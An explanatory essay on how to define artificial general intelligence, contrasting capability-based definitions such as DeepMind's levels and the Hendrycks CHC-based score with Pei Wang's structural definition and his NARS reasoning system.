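# Defining AGI by capability or by structure, and what limited resources mean for generality

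## Where the dispute comes from and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a long-standing goal of AI research, is a machine with general intelligence, as opposed to a program that does one job. Researchers took up the term in the early 2000s, and several large companies now say AGI is their aim, but nobody has settled what would count as reaching it. Fortune (2026) described two recent schemes for measuring it, one from Google DeepMind and one from a team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. Much of the disagreement is about the word "general", which can describe how much a system can do, usually compared with people, or how the system works, however weak it may be.

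Broad and Deep are two hypothetical systems. Broad can learn any simple task with some practice, such as noughts and crosses, a filing scheme, thirty words of Finnish or the controls of a toy crane. However much it practises, it never becomes good at anything hard, such as chess. Deep beats every human at chess and is also superb at predicting how proteins fold and finding proofs in one branch of geometry, but it cannot do or learn anything else. Which of them is closer to AGI?

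Some people will say that neither Broad nor Deep is close to AGI. If they have to choose, they may pick Deep, because it at least does things that human experts find difficult. Others will say that Broad is already a small AGI and that Deep is not on the way to becoming one.

The two camps focus on different quantities. *Capability* is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. *Generality* is how evenly its successes cover the different tasks within its reach, whatever that reach is. Broad has little capability and a great deal of generality, and Deep has the opposite. Neither quantity is defined until an evaluator makes three choices. The first is a *task distribution*, meaning the set of tasks on which to judge the system and the weight each one gets. Deep's builders could make it look very general by choosing a distribution that favors the tasks it does well. The second is a *difficulty*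 for each task, a number that may come from the task itself, the resources it demands or how well others do on it. The third is a *resource budget*, meaning the time, memory, computation, data or money the system may use.

Under a *capability definition*, whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do. Such definitions usually include a *performance floor*, a minimum level that a system must reach to count as AGI, regardless of its breadth. Broad falls below any floor near the human level. Under a *structural definition*, whether a system is AGI depends on how it works, for example on whether it keeps learning and manages its own resources. Broad might satisfy such a definition, but Deep would not because it cannot learn.

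### How the term arose

AI researchers described the goal of AGI before it had that name. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wrote of "general intelligent action". Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who has worked on general-purpose AI since the 1990s, quotes their explanation in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They meant the same scope of intelligence as human action shows, so that in any real situation a system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". With that last phrase, they conceded that a finite machine will not respond well to everything in any amount of time. They did not say how tight the limits could become before the action stopped being general. The comparison with humans suggests limits somewhere near ours, but the phrase on its own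 would still count Broad as general, because Broad behaves suitably in any situation that is simple enough.

By the 1990s few researchers were pursuing general-purpose intelligence. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had fallen short of its declared goal, as had Japan's Fifth Generation project. Wang recounts that mainstream researchers turned to practical problems and single cognitive functions, until "general-purpose intelligence" was close to a taboo subject. Then in 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the new term "AGI" became popular among people frustrated by this sort of success. They thought their colleagues had mistaken mastering single games for the original aim.

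The earliest known use of the term comes from outside the field, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any phase of industrial or military operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. This definition is based on capability, which is natural for a writer worried about a military that no longer depended on people.

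AI researchers did not notice the paper, and a small group of them invented the term again. Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) says that he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title around 2002. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel dropped it because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense", as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) summarises a slightly different account by Peter Voss, another AI developer. Voss recalls that he and a few others decided just after 2000 to return to the original goal of AI and found about a dozen researchers already working on it, and that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together.

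Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in November 2006. A first workshop had met in the Washington area that May, with around 40 researchers according to Wang's web page *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel and Wang published its proceedings in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), and the field has held an annual conference since 2008.

### Further along the road, or on another road

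The people who launched the term AGI did not all mean the same thing by it. The website Globaia prints two of their definitions. Voss defines an AGI as a computer system that matches or exceeds the real-time cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human. Pennachin and Goertzel define it as a program that can handle many kinds of complex problems in many fields and that runs itself, with "thoughts, worries, feelings" and a character of its own. Voss sets a high level of ability for the system to reach, while Pennachin and Goertzel describe a kind of system without comparing it to a human.

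Goertzel seems to have been aware of the difference. Goertzel (2007) noted that workshops on "human level intelligence" had begun to appear at mainstream AI conferences, and treated that phrase as a separate, related term. His own practical description of an AGI was a system able to reflect on itself and to learn and adapt creatively. In the 2011 post he added that he had formally separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, which opens a volume on the field's foundations, likewise describes an intelligence that is not restricted to a narrow set of problems and can generalise to fundamentally new areas.

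According to Wang, "human-level AI" and "strong AI", the two main rivals of "AGI", suggest a single scale on which existing systems rank low and research has to move them up. Many AGI researchers, including Wang, don't take "general" to suggest the same, because they hold that a general-purpose system differs in kind from a large collection of special-purpose systems joined together. In their view, conventional AI was heading in the wrong direction, so going faster would not have helped. If there is a single scale, Deep needs a wider range of skills, Broad needs to get better at the skills it has, and which of them has further to go depends only on how we score range and skill level. If Wang is right, adding a hundred more expert-level skills to Deep would bring it no closer to AGI.

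The human-level meaning has since become more common, at least among companies, most of which now describe AGI by what it could do compared with a person. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of definitions from 1947 to 2025, labels most of its entries by whether they concern process, generality, performance or impact. All seven entries attributed to companies or their staff are labelled "performance", and only one, from Google DeepMind, is also labelled "generality". This is weak evidence, because the labels are one compiler's judgement and the selection is not systematic, but it fits the general impression.

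Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School who was doing AI research when the term spread, told Scientific American that AGI was "a pejorative". In her view, it divided computer scientists into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, and made the more limited aims of the second group look frivolous. Her objection has some basis. Goertzel avoided the terms "Real AI" and "strong AI" partly because their opposites would insult other people's systems, and he pointed out that Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. But the publisher's text for Goertzel and Pennachin's book still contrasts AGI with "run-of-the-mill" AI research.

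Bryson also points out that many of the narrow goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence more widely. This counts against the claim that mainstream research was heading in the wrong direction, but does not refute it, because a technique can be useful for a goal that its inventors were not pursuing. It matters to the definition of AGI because it means that two sorts of system can differ in kind without coming from different sorts of research.

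### Five ways to say what AI is

Wang's classification covers definitions of AI as a whole, and it is the best available guide to where the AGI dispute fits among them. He reduces an agent to three sequences: the percepts *P* it receives over time, the internal states *S* it passes through, and the actions *A* it takes. Every working definition of AI then amounts to a claim that a computer should be like a human in some respect, and the five families of definitions differ in which respect they choose.

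| Wang's name | What must be alike in human and computer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-AI | *P*, *S* and *A*, all three | Projects that model the brain |
| Behaviour-AI | *P* and *A* | The Turing test |
| Capability-AI | Particular problems and the solutions to them | Nilsson's "employment test" |
| Function-AI | The function *f* that turns one problem into one solution, *a* = *f*(*p*) | Textbook treatments of search, planning or learning |
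| Principle-AI | The function *F* that turns a whole history of percepts into a whole history of actions, *A* = *F*(*P*) | Theories of rational decision |

Structure-AI is different from a structural definition of AGI, despite the similar names. Structure-AI means copying the brain, so that the machine goes through the same internal changes as a human brain given similar input. A structural definition requires a system to have certain general features, such as learning throughout its life, but does not specify what the system consists of. Its nearest relative in Wang's scheme is Principle-AI. Wang rejects Structure-AI as too centred on humans, using the old comparison to flight. Flying and flying like a bird are both possible engineering goals, but an engineer who confuses them will reject good aeroplanes.

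Behaviour-AI requires less, since only outward conduct has to match a person's, but it still excludes any intelligence that does not act like a person. Alan Turing acknowledged this limit when he proposed his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He treated passing as a sufficient condition for thinking, but granted that a machine might think without being able to pass.

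Capability definitions of AGI descend from Capability-AI. Marvin Minsky took intelligence to be "the ability to solve hard problems", and Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Wang objects that no principle explains why the problems on such a list need intelligence when others do not. If they need it because only human minds can solve them, then each one drops off the list as soon as a machine succeeds. He adds that people do not usually call a method intelligent when it merely tries every possibility, even if it solves the problem perfectly. A defender can reply that an employer, or a government worried about unemployment, cares whether the job gets done and has no reason to care how elegant the method is. That seems right for those purposes, and it shows how much the definition depends on them. Nilsson's own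 position was mixed, because he tested by capability but recommended a structure as the way to pass. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes him arguing that researchers should aim for "general-purpose, educable systems" able to learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than build a special system for each.

Most textbooks follow Function-AI in dividing the subject, with a chapter each for reasoning, learning, planning and so on. This approach has given the field exact problems and working algorithms. According to Wang, it has also fragmented the field, because researchers specify each function in isolation, on assumptions that prove incompatible when somebody tries to combine the functions.

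Researchers in Principle-AI look for one rule that holds throughout a system's life and for every type of problem it meets. Examples include Wang's definition of intelligence as, roughly, adaptation when knowledge and resources are insufficient, and Marcus Hutter's theory, which equates intelligence with maximising expected reward. Wang admits that many colleagues dismiss the search as "physics envy", and that most people will stay unconvinced until somebody builds a system on such a principle and others recognise it as intelligent.

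Wang denies that the five are views of a single target that will eventually converge, because progress on one does not imply progress on another. His discussion of superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, illustrates this. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can surpass people and keep improving, since their set grows while the human set stays roughly fixed. If it is a set of principles, a machine that follows them may be much more powerful than a person at particular problems, but there is no higher kind of intelligence for a successor to reach.

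### What a definition has to do

Some of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of definition. A *dictionary definition* reports how people use a word, and a survey could establish it. A *working definition* prescribes a use, and a research group adopts one to say what it is trying to build. Showing that most people use the word differently doesn't refute a working definition. Some working definitions are still better than others, and Wang judges them by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950, when he wanted to replace the everyday notion of probability with a precise concept.

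The first requirement is *similarity to usage*. For intelligence, Wang takes this to mean that the definition must apply to ordinary human beings, allow for intelligent animals and machines, and exclude a program that sorts a list. *Exactness* requires a boundary that people can apply, or at least a way to determine the degree if the concept comes in degrees. Defining intelligence by "mind" or "thinking" doesn't achieve this, because those terms are vague too. *Fruitfulness* means that the definition helps a designer decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. *Simplicity* requires a few essential features from which many others follow.

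The four criteria can conflict, and Wang concedes that each researcher weighs them subjectively. He probably gives simplicity a lot of weight, since *Objective and Path*, an outline for his course, recommends defining intelligence by principles for the sake of simplicity, elegance, consistency and identity. Similarity to usage helps less with AGI than with intelligence, because people have used the term "AGI" in two ways since its first years and each side can claim to respect one of them. Exactness favors capability definitions only if they specify the tasks and the level of performance, which many do not. Fruitfulness depends on who is using the definition, because an engineer wants to know what to build, while a legislator needs to know which systems a rule covers. Wang told *Scientific American* that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI would be "simply impossible".

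## AGI as human-level performance across many tasks

Defining AGI by capability lets evaluators rely on what they can observe. Anyone who reads both languages can check whether a system translated a contract correctly without knowing how the system works inside. In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. They add that what a machine can do is much easier to measure and matters more for predicting its effects. They reject definitions that depend on consciousness because scientists have no agreed way of detecting it in a machine. They also do not require an AGI to resemble the brain, since the transformer networks behind current language models perform well without learning as people do.

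A capability definition also reflects why most people care about AGI. A translator can lose her job to a machine regardless of how it works, and software that can break into a power grid is dangerous however it learned to do so. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind accordingly link risks to levels of performance. They expect economic disruption and job losses once general systems match experts, and they place most of the existential risk at higher levels. Ordinary usage also emphasizes capability, since most of the nine definitions they reviewed concern what an AGI can accomplish.

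The team's reasons for ignoring inner workings are partly practical. In a footnote, they acknowledge that research into what networks compute internally may one day provide measures of process, which could then be part of a definition. Someone who holds the capability view for this reason could accept a structural definition in principle, and doubts only that anyone can apply one yet.

### Work as the yardstick

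Nilsson's employment test scores machines by the fraction of human jobs they could do acceptably, meaning well enough for an employer to tolerate. Progress is a rise in that fraction, with no single moment of success.

Deep would score close to zero, because hardly anyone's job consists only of chess, protein folding and geometry. Broad might score slightly higher, because it could do the few jobs that contain nothing hard. The scores would depend on how jobs are weighted. Counting each occupation once gives judges the same weight as cashiers, while counting each worker once gives cashiers far more. Because only whole jobs count, a system that could do nine-tenths of the work in every job, but all of the work in none, would score zero even though it would greatly disrupt the labor market.

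OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by Morris and colleagues). This is stricter than Nilsson's test in three ways, since it sets a threshold ("most"), requires the machine to outperform people, and requires autonomy. A system that did every office job as well as an average employee would pass Nilsson's test for those jobs but fail OpenAI's.

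Morris and colleagues like that the charter's definition doesn't depend on how a system works, but they note that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They also object that a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it. A capable machine that the law bars from practising medicine would produce no economic value in medicine, and it seems wrong for its status as AGI to depend on that. They would instead judge a system by its potential, whether or not anyone deploys it. They also infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not mean to include physical work such as plumbing. If so, the definition covers much less than its wording suggests.

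Economic value is a doubtful sign of generality because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues point out in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). This is a good objection to defining AGI by profit, but a weaker one to the charter, since the iPhone does not outperform people at most kinds of work. A more serious problem for the charter is that its standard changes over time. Once a machine does a task very cheaply, the price of that task falls and people turn to other work, so a system built in 2030 would be compared with people doing different work than one built in 2018. The wording also leaves much to judgement. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as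 GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

### Performance and generality as two axes

Morris and colleagues placed AI systems on a grid to describe progress toward AGI as well as AGI itself. The vertical axis, *performance*, is how a system compares with people at a given task. The horizontal axis, *generality*, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. Systems are either narrow or general, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

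| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
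| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

These ratings date from 2023. Each is the minimum level a system reaches on *most* tasks, so a system can exceed its rating on some tasks. The percentiles count only people who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English prose is compared with that of literate adults who are fluent in English.

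On this grid, Deep is Superhuman Narrow AI. Broad is an "Emerging AGI" if its simple skills at least match those of an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues, who firmly favor defining AGI by capability, thus apply the term even to a general system well below skilled adults, provided it performs at least as well as an unskilled human. A weaker system with the same breadth would have no row, because Level 0 is for things that are not AI.

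Morris and colleagues include the ability to learn new skills in their definition because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Since their definition ignores process, they treat learning as one more kind of performance, which an evaluator can test by setting an unfamiliar task and seeing whether the system improves, regardless of how. A structural definition may also require the ability to learn, but as a property of how the system runs.

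The two axes are not fully independent. If generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target, raising the target shrinks the range. For example, the grid's general column lists ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI, while its narrow column lists the best language models as Competent at a subset of tasks, such as short essays and simple code, so the same kind of system counts as general by a low standard but narrow by a higher one. Generality in the other sense, how evenly a system succeeds within its own reach, need not change when an evaluator raises the target.

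"Competent AGI" is also harder to reach than the word "competent" suggests. Few people match the median skilled adult in accountancy, Finnish, violin technique and contract law all at once, and the more specialised tasks the benchmark contains, the fewer people would pass. Shane Legg, one of the paper's co-authors, has more recently used "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the sorts of cognitive task that people can typically do, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of what human minds can achieve. Morris and colleagues place Legg's older definition of AGI, which is very similar to "minimal AGI", at the Competent level. However, matching a typical person is a different standard from matching a typical skilled practitioner, and the gap is very large for tasks that most people never learn.

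Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the generality axis of the DeepMind grid. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that a scale with only "narrow" and "general" gives too little information to forecast a system's effects on society. Their alternative, designed for AI systems that pursue goals, has five levels above zero. An agent at the first level masters a single task, such as one game. An agent at the second masters a family of related tasks, and one at the third can work in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic. The fourth level covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and the fifth covers all of them. They put AlphaGo at the first level, a Waymo self-driving car at the second, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could use software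 tools, at the third. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change to the DeepMind grid, adding a third column between narrow and general.

The objection seems right, since a Go program and a self-driving car differ in breadth but share a column in the original grid. The new scale also separates breadth from skill, since two chat models of very different ability share a level. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels with words such as "mastery" and "successfully" without setting a standard for them. Broad belongs near the top if success means doing the easy tasks in a domain, but near the bottom if it means doing the hard ones. Two evaluators could not expect to agree without something like the DeepMind percentiles.

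### A battery of human tests

Morris and colleagues deliberately offered no benchmark, leaving open which tasks it should include and what share of them a general system must pass. Hendrycks and colleagues specify both. They define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Specifying a well-educated adult removes one source of confusion, because other definitions differ widely about whom the AI must match. For example, one sample definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to exceed the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

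The tests come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people large collections of tests and looking for scores that tend to rise and fall together. The hierarchy has a general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes one standard list of sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains out of the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a score of 100% means AGI.

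| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

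Many of the tests are easy for people, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day, tracing a path through a maze or saying whether two rhythms are the same. GPT-5 did very well at calculus but scored nothing for remembering yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this uneven profile "jagged", and they warn that engineers often hide the gaps. A model with no lasting memory can seem to have one when engineers feed it a long record of past work each time. This method takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

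In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* relies on the same table. GPT-5's 57% is the score of a 2025 model, so it cannot serve as an estimate for current ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58%, a difference too small to matter here.

Although this is a capability definition, it would rank Broad far above Deep. Deep could earn at most the 2% available for geometry, plus a little for its other specialities. Broad would lose the points for calculus and harder reasoning, but it could earn points for learning a new association, following a sequence of steps or comparing two shapes. Weighting many modest tests equally rewards breadth, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended. Whether a capability definition favors the specialist therefore depends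 on the task distribution.

The score also accounts for time, through the Speed domain. GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4 there, partly because it processes images and sound slowly and often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. No domain measures how much computation or money a system uses, so a system that needs a data center can get the same score as an equally fast one that runs on a phone.

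*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to adding up domain scores because a simple average allows exceptional performance in one domain to hide the complete absence of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the point. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile beside the total. The objection has little effect on their definition, because AGI requires 100%, and at that threshold no strength can make up for a missing ability, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how far a failing system appears to be from AGI. A total of 57% can mislead about that distance, because the remaining 43 points may not be as easy to gain as the first 57.

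Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a perfect score represents somebody who has mastered every tested dimension, which is more than a college degree implies. An educated adult who cannot tell which of two notes is higher may lose the point for musical judgement, and so fall short of a standard named after educated adults. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark for their future benchmark to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent even though they don't perform consistently across all possible tasks.

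How well human tests carry over to machines is also uncertain. When a person repeats a list of digits backwards, we can infer something about the rest of her memory because the two go together in people, but they may not in a machine. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychometric tests might lack validity for computer systems until somebody had checked them. Hendrycks and colleagues respond in part by specifying tasks instead of fixed sets of questions. An evaluator can then rephrase an item or use a better test when one appears, but this also means graders can disagree about the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, finds that existing benchmarks do not allow robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the psychometric approach highly for its precise reference group, but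 notes that it never settles whether a system may wait for a prompt or has to act on its own initiative.

### Problems that machines have solved

Wang complains that problems stop counting as tests of intelligence once machines solve them. Chess, for example, seemed to require intelligence until Deep Blue won, and many people then decided that it required only fast search. If this always happens, no machine can ever qualify as intelligent, because people will conclude from each success that the task didn't require intelligence.

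Hendrycks and colleagues make the same complaint, calling AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", and respond by fixing the list in advance. GPT-5 keeps its ten points for mathematics even if everyone now thinks calculus is mechanical. This stops the list from shrinking, but Wang also asked why *these* problems belong on it. The answer from CHC theory is that a century of testing has shown which abilities make up human cognition. Wang would probably reply that this explains why the list describes people, but not why a machine should have the same abilities.

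Morris and colleagues instead propose a living benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks, because they argue that nobody can list everything a general system could do. Companies can train for a fixed test, and adding new tasks guards against that. But a living benchmark favours sceptics. To show that a system is not an AGI at some level, they need only find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, and a determined sceptic can usually find another. Morris and colleagues answer that the remaining failures will at some point be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice, but they do not say who decides when that point has come.

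Wang's objection is therefore strongest against using solved problems to explain what intelligence is. It is a weaker reason to give up capability definitions of AGI, because the people who use them mostly want to know what machines can do, and a chess program plays just as well whether or not we call it intelligent.

### Abilities that last

A second criticism, published in October 2025 within days of the Hendrycks paper, is that a checklist records abilities but leaves out the mechanisms that keep them together. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that general intelligence is a "homeostatic property cluster", a term philosophers of science use for a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are the standard example. Members of a species share many features, though with exceptions and unclear boundaries,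 because they share ancestors and breed with one another. Reynolds argues that reasoning, memory and perception similarly support one another in a person, who can compensate when one of them is under strain.

He draws two complaints from this. The first is that a slow system and an amnesic system count as equally deficient under equal weights, although the slow one can still learn from experience and the amnesic one cannot. He suggests basing the weights partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and partly on a judgement about which abilities depend on which. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

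These weights do not support Reynolds's argument. They raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64% when applied to the published domain scores, because its worst domain, memory storage, now counts for less. Reynolds calls the numbers provisional and wants laboratories to report a range of scores, so this result does not refute his idea. But it suggests that correlations among people, nearly all of whom can form memories, are a poor guide to the importance of an ability that a machine may lack entirely.

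His other complaint is about testing a system once. Suppose a model scores 70% at reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in a fresh session. Then the first score measured something temporary. Reynolds proposes three indices, each running from 0 to 1. The first measures whether the pattern of strong and weak domains survives delays, rephrased questions and the removal of aids. The second measures how much of what the system learned in one session remains after one, three and seven days. The third measures whether repeated attempts with feedback reduce its errors. He combines them by a geometric mean,

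*CSI* = (*p* × *d* × *e*)^(1/3),

where *p*, *d* and *e* are the three indices. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give about 0.54, while an ordinary average would give 0.67, so a serious weakness in one index drags the total down. His worked figures are all illustrations, and he reports no measurements of real models.

A defender of the checklist can answer part of this. Hendrycks and colleagues already test memory across days, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions in case a company has trained on them. The fall from 70% to 30% is also unlikely in a model whose internal parameters stay fixed between sessions, unless its first score depended on material it had been given. The first index is also undefined for a system that scores 100% in every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues would call an AGI. The index is a correlation between two profiles, and that system's profile would have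 no variation to correlate.

Reynolds' test for aids is harder to dismiss. He compares two imaginary systems that both score 80% at retrieving information when all their tools work. When the tools are damaged, the first system's score falls to 45% and the second's to 70%. When the tools are removed, the scores fall to 20% and 65%. An ordinary evaluation would score the systems equally, although the first gets most of its ability from its tools. But an evaluator can discover this by testing performance under more conditions, without examining the systems' internal mechanisms. Reynolds argues from mechanisms, but what he asks laboratories to do is compatible with a capability definition.

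It is harder to decide whether the database counts as part of the system. If customers will always have the model and its database together, an employer has good reason to judge them together, and the 80% figure is the one that matters for jobs. Someone who wants to know whether the model itself is general will prefer the 20% figure. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a benchmark should allow tools and suggest that the answer may vary by task.

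## AGI as adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources

Unlike Reynolds's indices, which still measure performance, Wang's definition doesn't specify any level of performance. Since 1995 he has defined intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He regards AGI as a newer name for AI's original goal, so this is also his definition of AGI.

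Wang arrived at his definition of intelligence by asking what ordinary computing leaves out. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer specifies the correct output for each input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm on a machine. This method fails if nobody can say exactly what the output should be, if nobody knows an algorithm, or if the algorithm needs more time or memory than the machine has. Someone choosing a career or calming a crying baby faces at least one of these obstacles and usually manages anyway. Wang suspects that this ability is intelligence, and he sees no reason why computers could not have it.

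### Finite, real-time and open

"Insufficient knowledge and resources" refers to three conditions under which a system normally works. The system is *finite*, so its speed and memory stay roughly constant. Every physical machine is finite, but Wang also requires the system to manage its limits rather than spend time and memory until they run out. It works in *real time*, so a new task can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and an answer loses value as time passes. It is also *open*, so people may tell it or ask of it anything, as long as they use a form it can take in. A system that reads only English may ignore a request in Finnish, but it must not ignore an English sentence because it contradicts the system's beliefs, or an English request because the system has never done anything similar.

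"Insufficient" resources are a stricter condition than "limited" ones. A pocket calculator has very limited memory, but it never runs short because it accepts only sums it can do. Wang makes this point about Herbert Simon's *bounded rationality*, the idea that people choose sensibly within limits on their time and information. A system could stay within such limits trivially, by rejecting every task beyond its range. Deep in effect does this, since people can ask it only about chess, proteins and one branch of geometry. Broad accepts any task but does badly at the hard ones.

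The conditions describe a system's overall situation, and some individual tasks will still be easy for it. Wang argues that the shortage exists when the system starts a task, so completing the task satisfactorily doesn't show that the system had enough knowledge and resources from the start. A student who finds a proof in an exam knew all the premises beforehand, but she didn't know which steps to take and had no time to try them all. This seems right, but it means that an observer cannot tell from a finished answer whether the system was short of knowledge or resources, since a program that had stored the proof would give the same answer as the student.

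A system with too little knowledge and too few resources cannot guarantee that its answers are correct or the best available. The future may not resemble the past, and with limited time the system has to leave some possibilities unexamined, one of which may have been better.

### Why the attempt counts

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a system draws on its past experience to predict what will happen and to decide how to allocate its limited resources. This happens within one system's lifetime, unlike evolution, in which changes in a species arise without regard to experience and selection then keeps some of them.

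Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a taxi driver has learned over ten years which streets are clear at five o'clock. One night the city closes a bridge, and her usual routes now lead into the worst of the traffic. For Wang, what she learned was still adaptive, because her experience supported it. If only success counted, the bridge closure would have made her less intelligent overnight. That is a good reason to count attempts, but evaluators can observe success much more easily than whether a system drew sensible conclusions from its experience.

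It follows that the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", however impressive that ability may be. In animals we call this instinct, and in machines Wang calls it computation. He considers intelligence useful when conditions change, but slowly enough for experience to remain a guide. Where little changes, a fixed procedure is usually simpler and more efficient, and where everything changes unpredictably, neither approach works.

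A system with hardly any skills can therefore be intelligent, while Deep, which beats everyone at chess, has no intelligence. Wang accepts both results, and he advises designers who already have an efficient program for a job to use it instead of his own system.

### How NARS handles a task

That system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Its designers build in a grammar, a set of inference rules and the routines that control memory, but nearly all its beliefs and skills come from experience. It is called "non-axiomatic" because every belief it acquires is open to revision, unlike an axiom.

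Suppose NARS controls a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Somebody asks it to take a parcel to the third floor while it is looking for a charging point and answering a visitor's question. NARS gives each task a priority based on experience and divides its processing time accordingly, rather than finishing one task before starting the next.

It then looks for beliefs that bear on the parcel. Each belief carries two numbers that record the evidence for it. If the system has *w* pieces of evidence, of which *w*⁺ are favorable, then in the usual version of the logic

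*frequency* = *w*⁺/*w* and *confidence* = *w*/(*w* + 1).

Frequency measures how favorable the evidence is, and confidence measures how much of it there is. Say the robot has tried the lift eight times and reached the right floor seven times. The belief that the lift works has a frequency of 0.875 and a confidence of about 0.89. The robot has used a ramp at the back of the building once, successfully, so the belief that the ramp works has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of only 0.5. To compare the two routes, NARS computes an expectation,

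*e* = *confidence* × (*frequency* − ½) + ½,

which pulls a belief with little evidence towards one half. The lift gets 0.83 and the ramp 0.75, so the robot takes the lift.

By Thursday the lift has failed three more times, so it has worked in seven of eleven attempts. Its frequency has fallen to 0.64, but its confidence has risen to 0.92 because there is more evidence. The expectation is 0.625, and the robot now goes to the ramp when given the same request.

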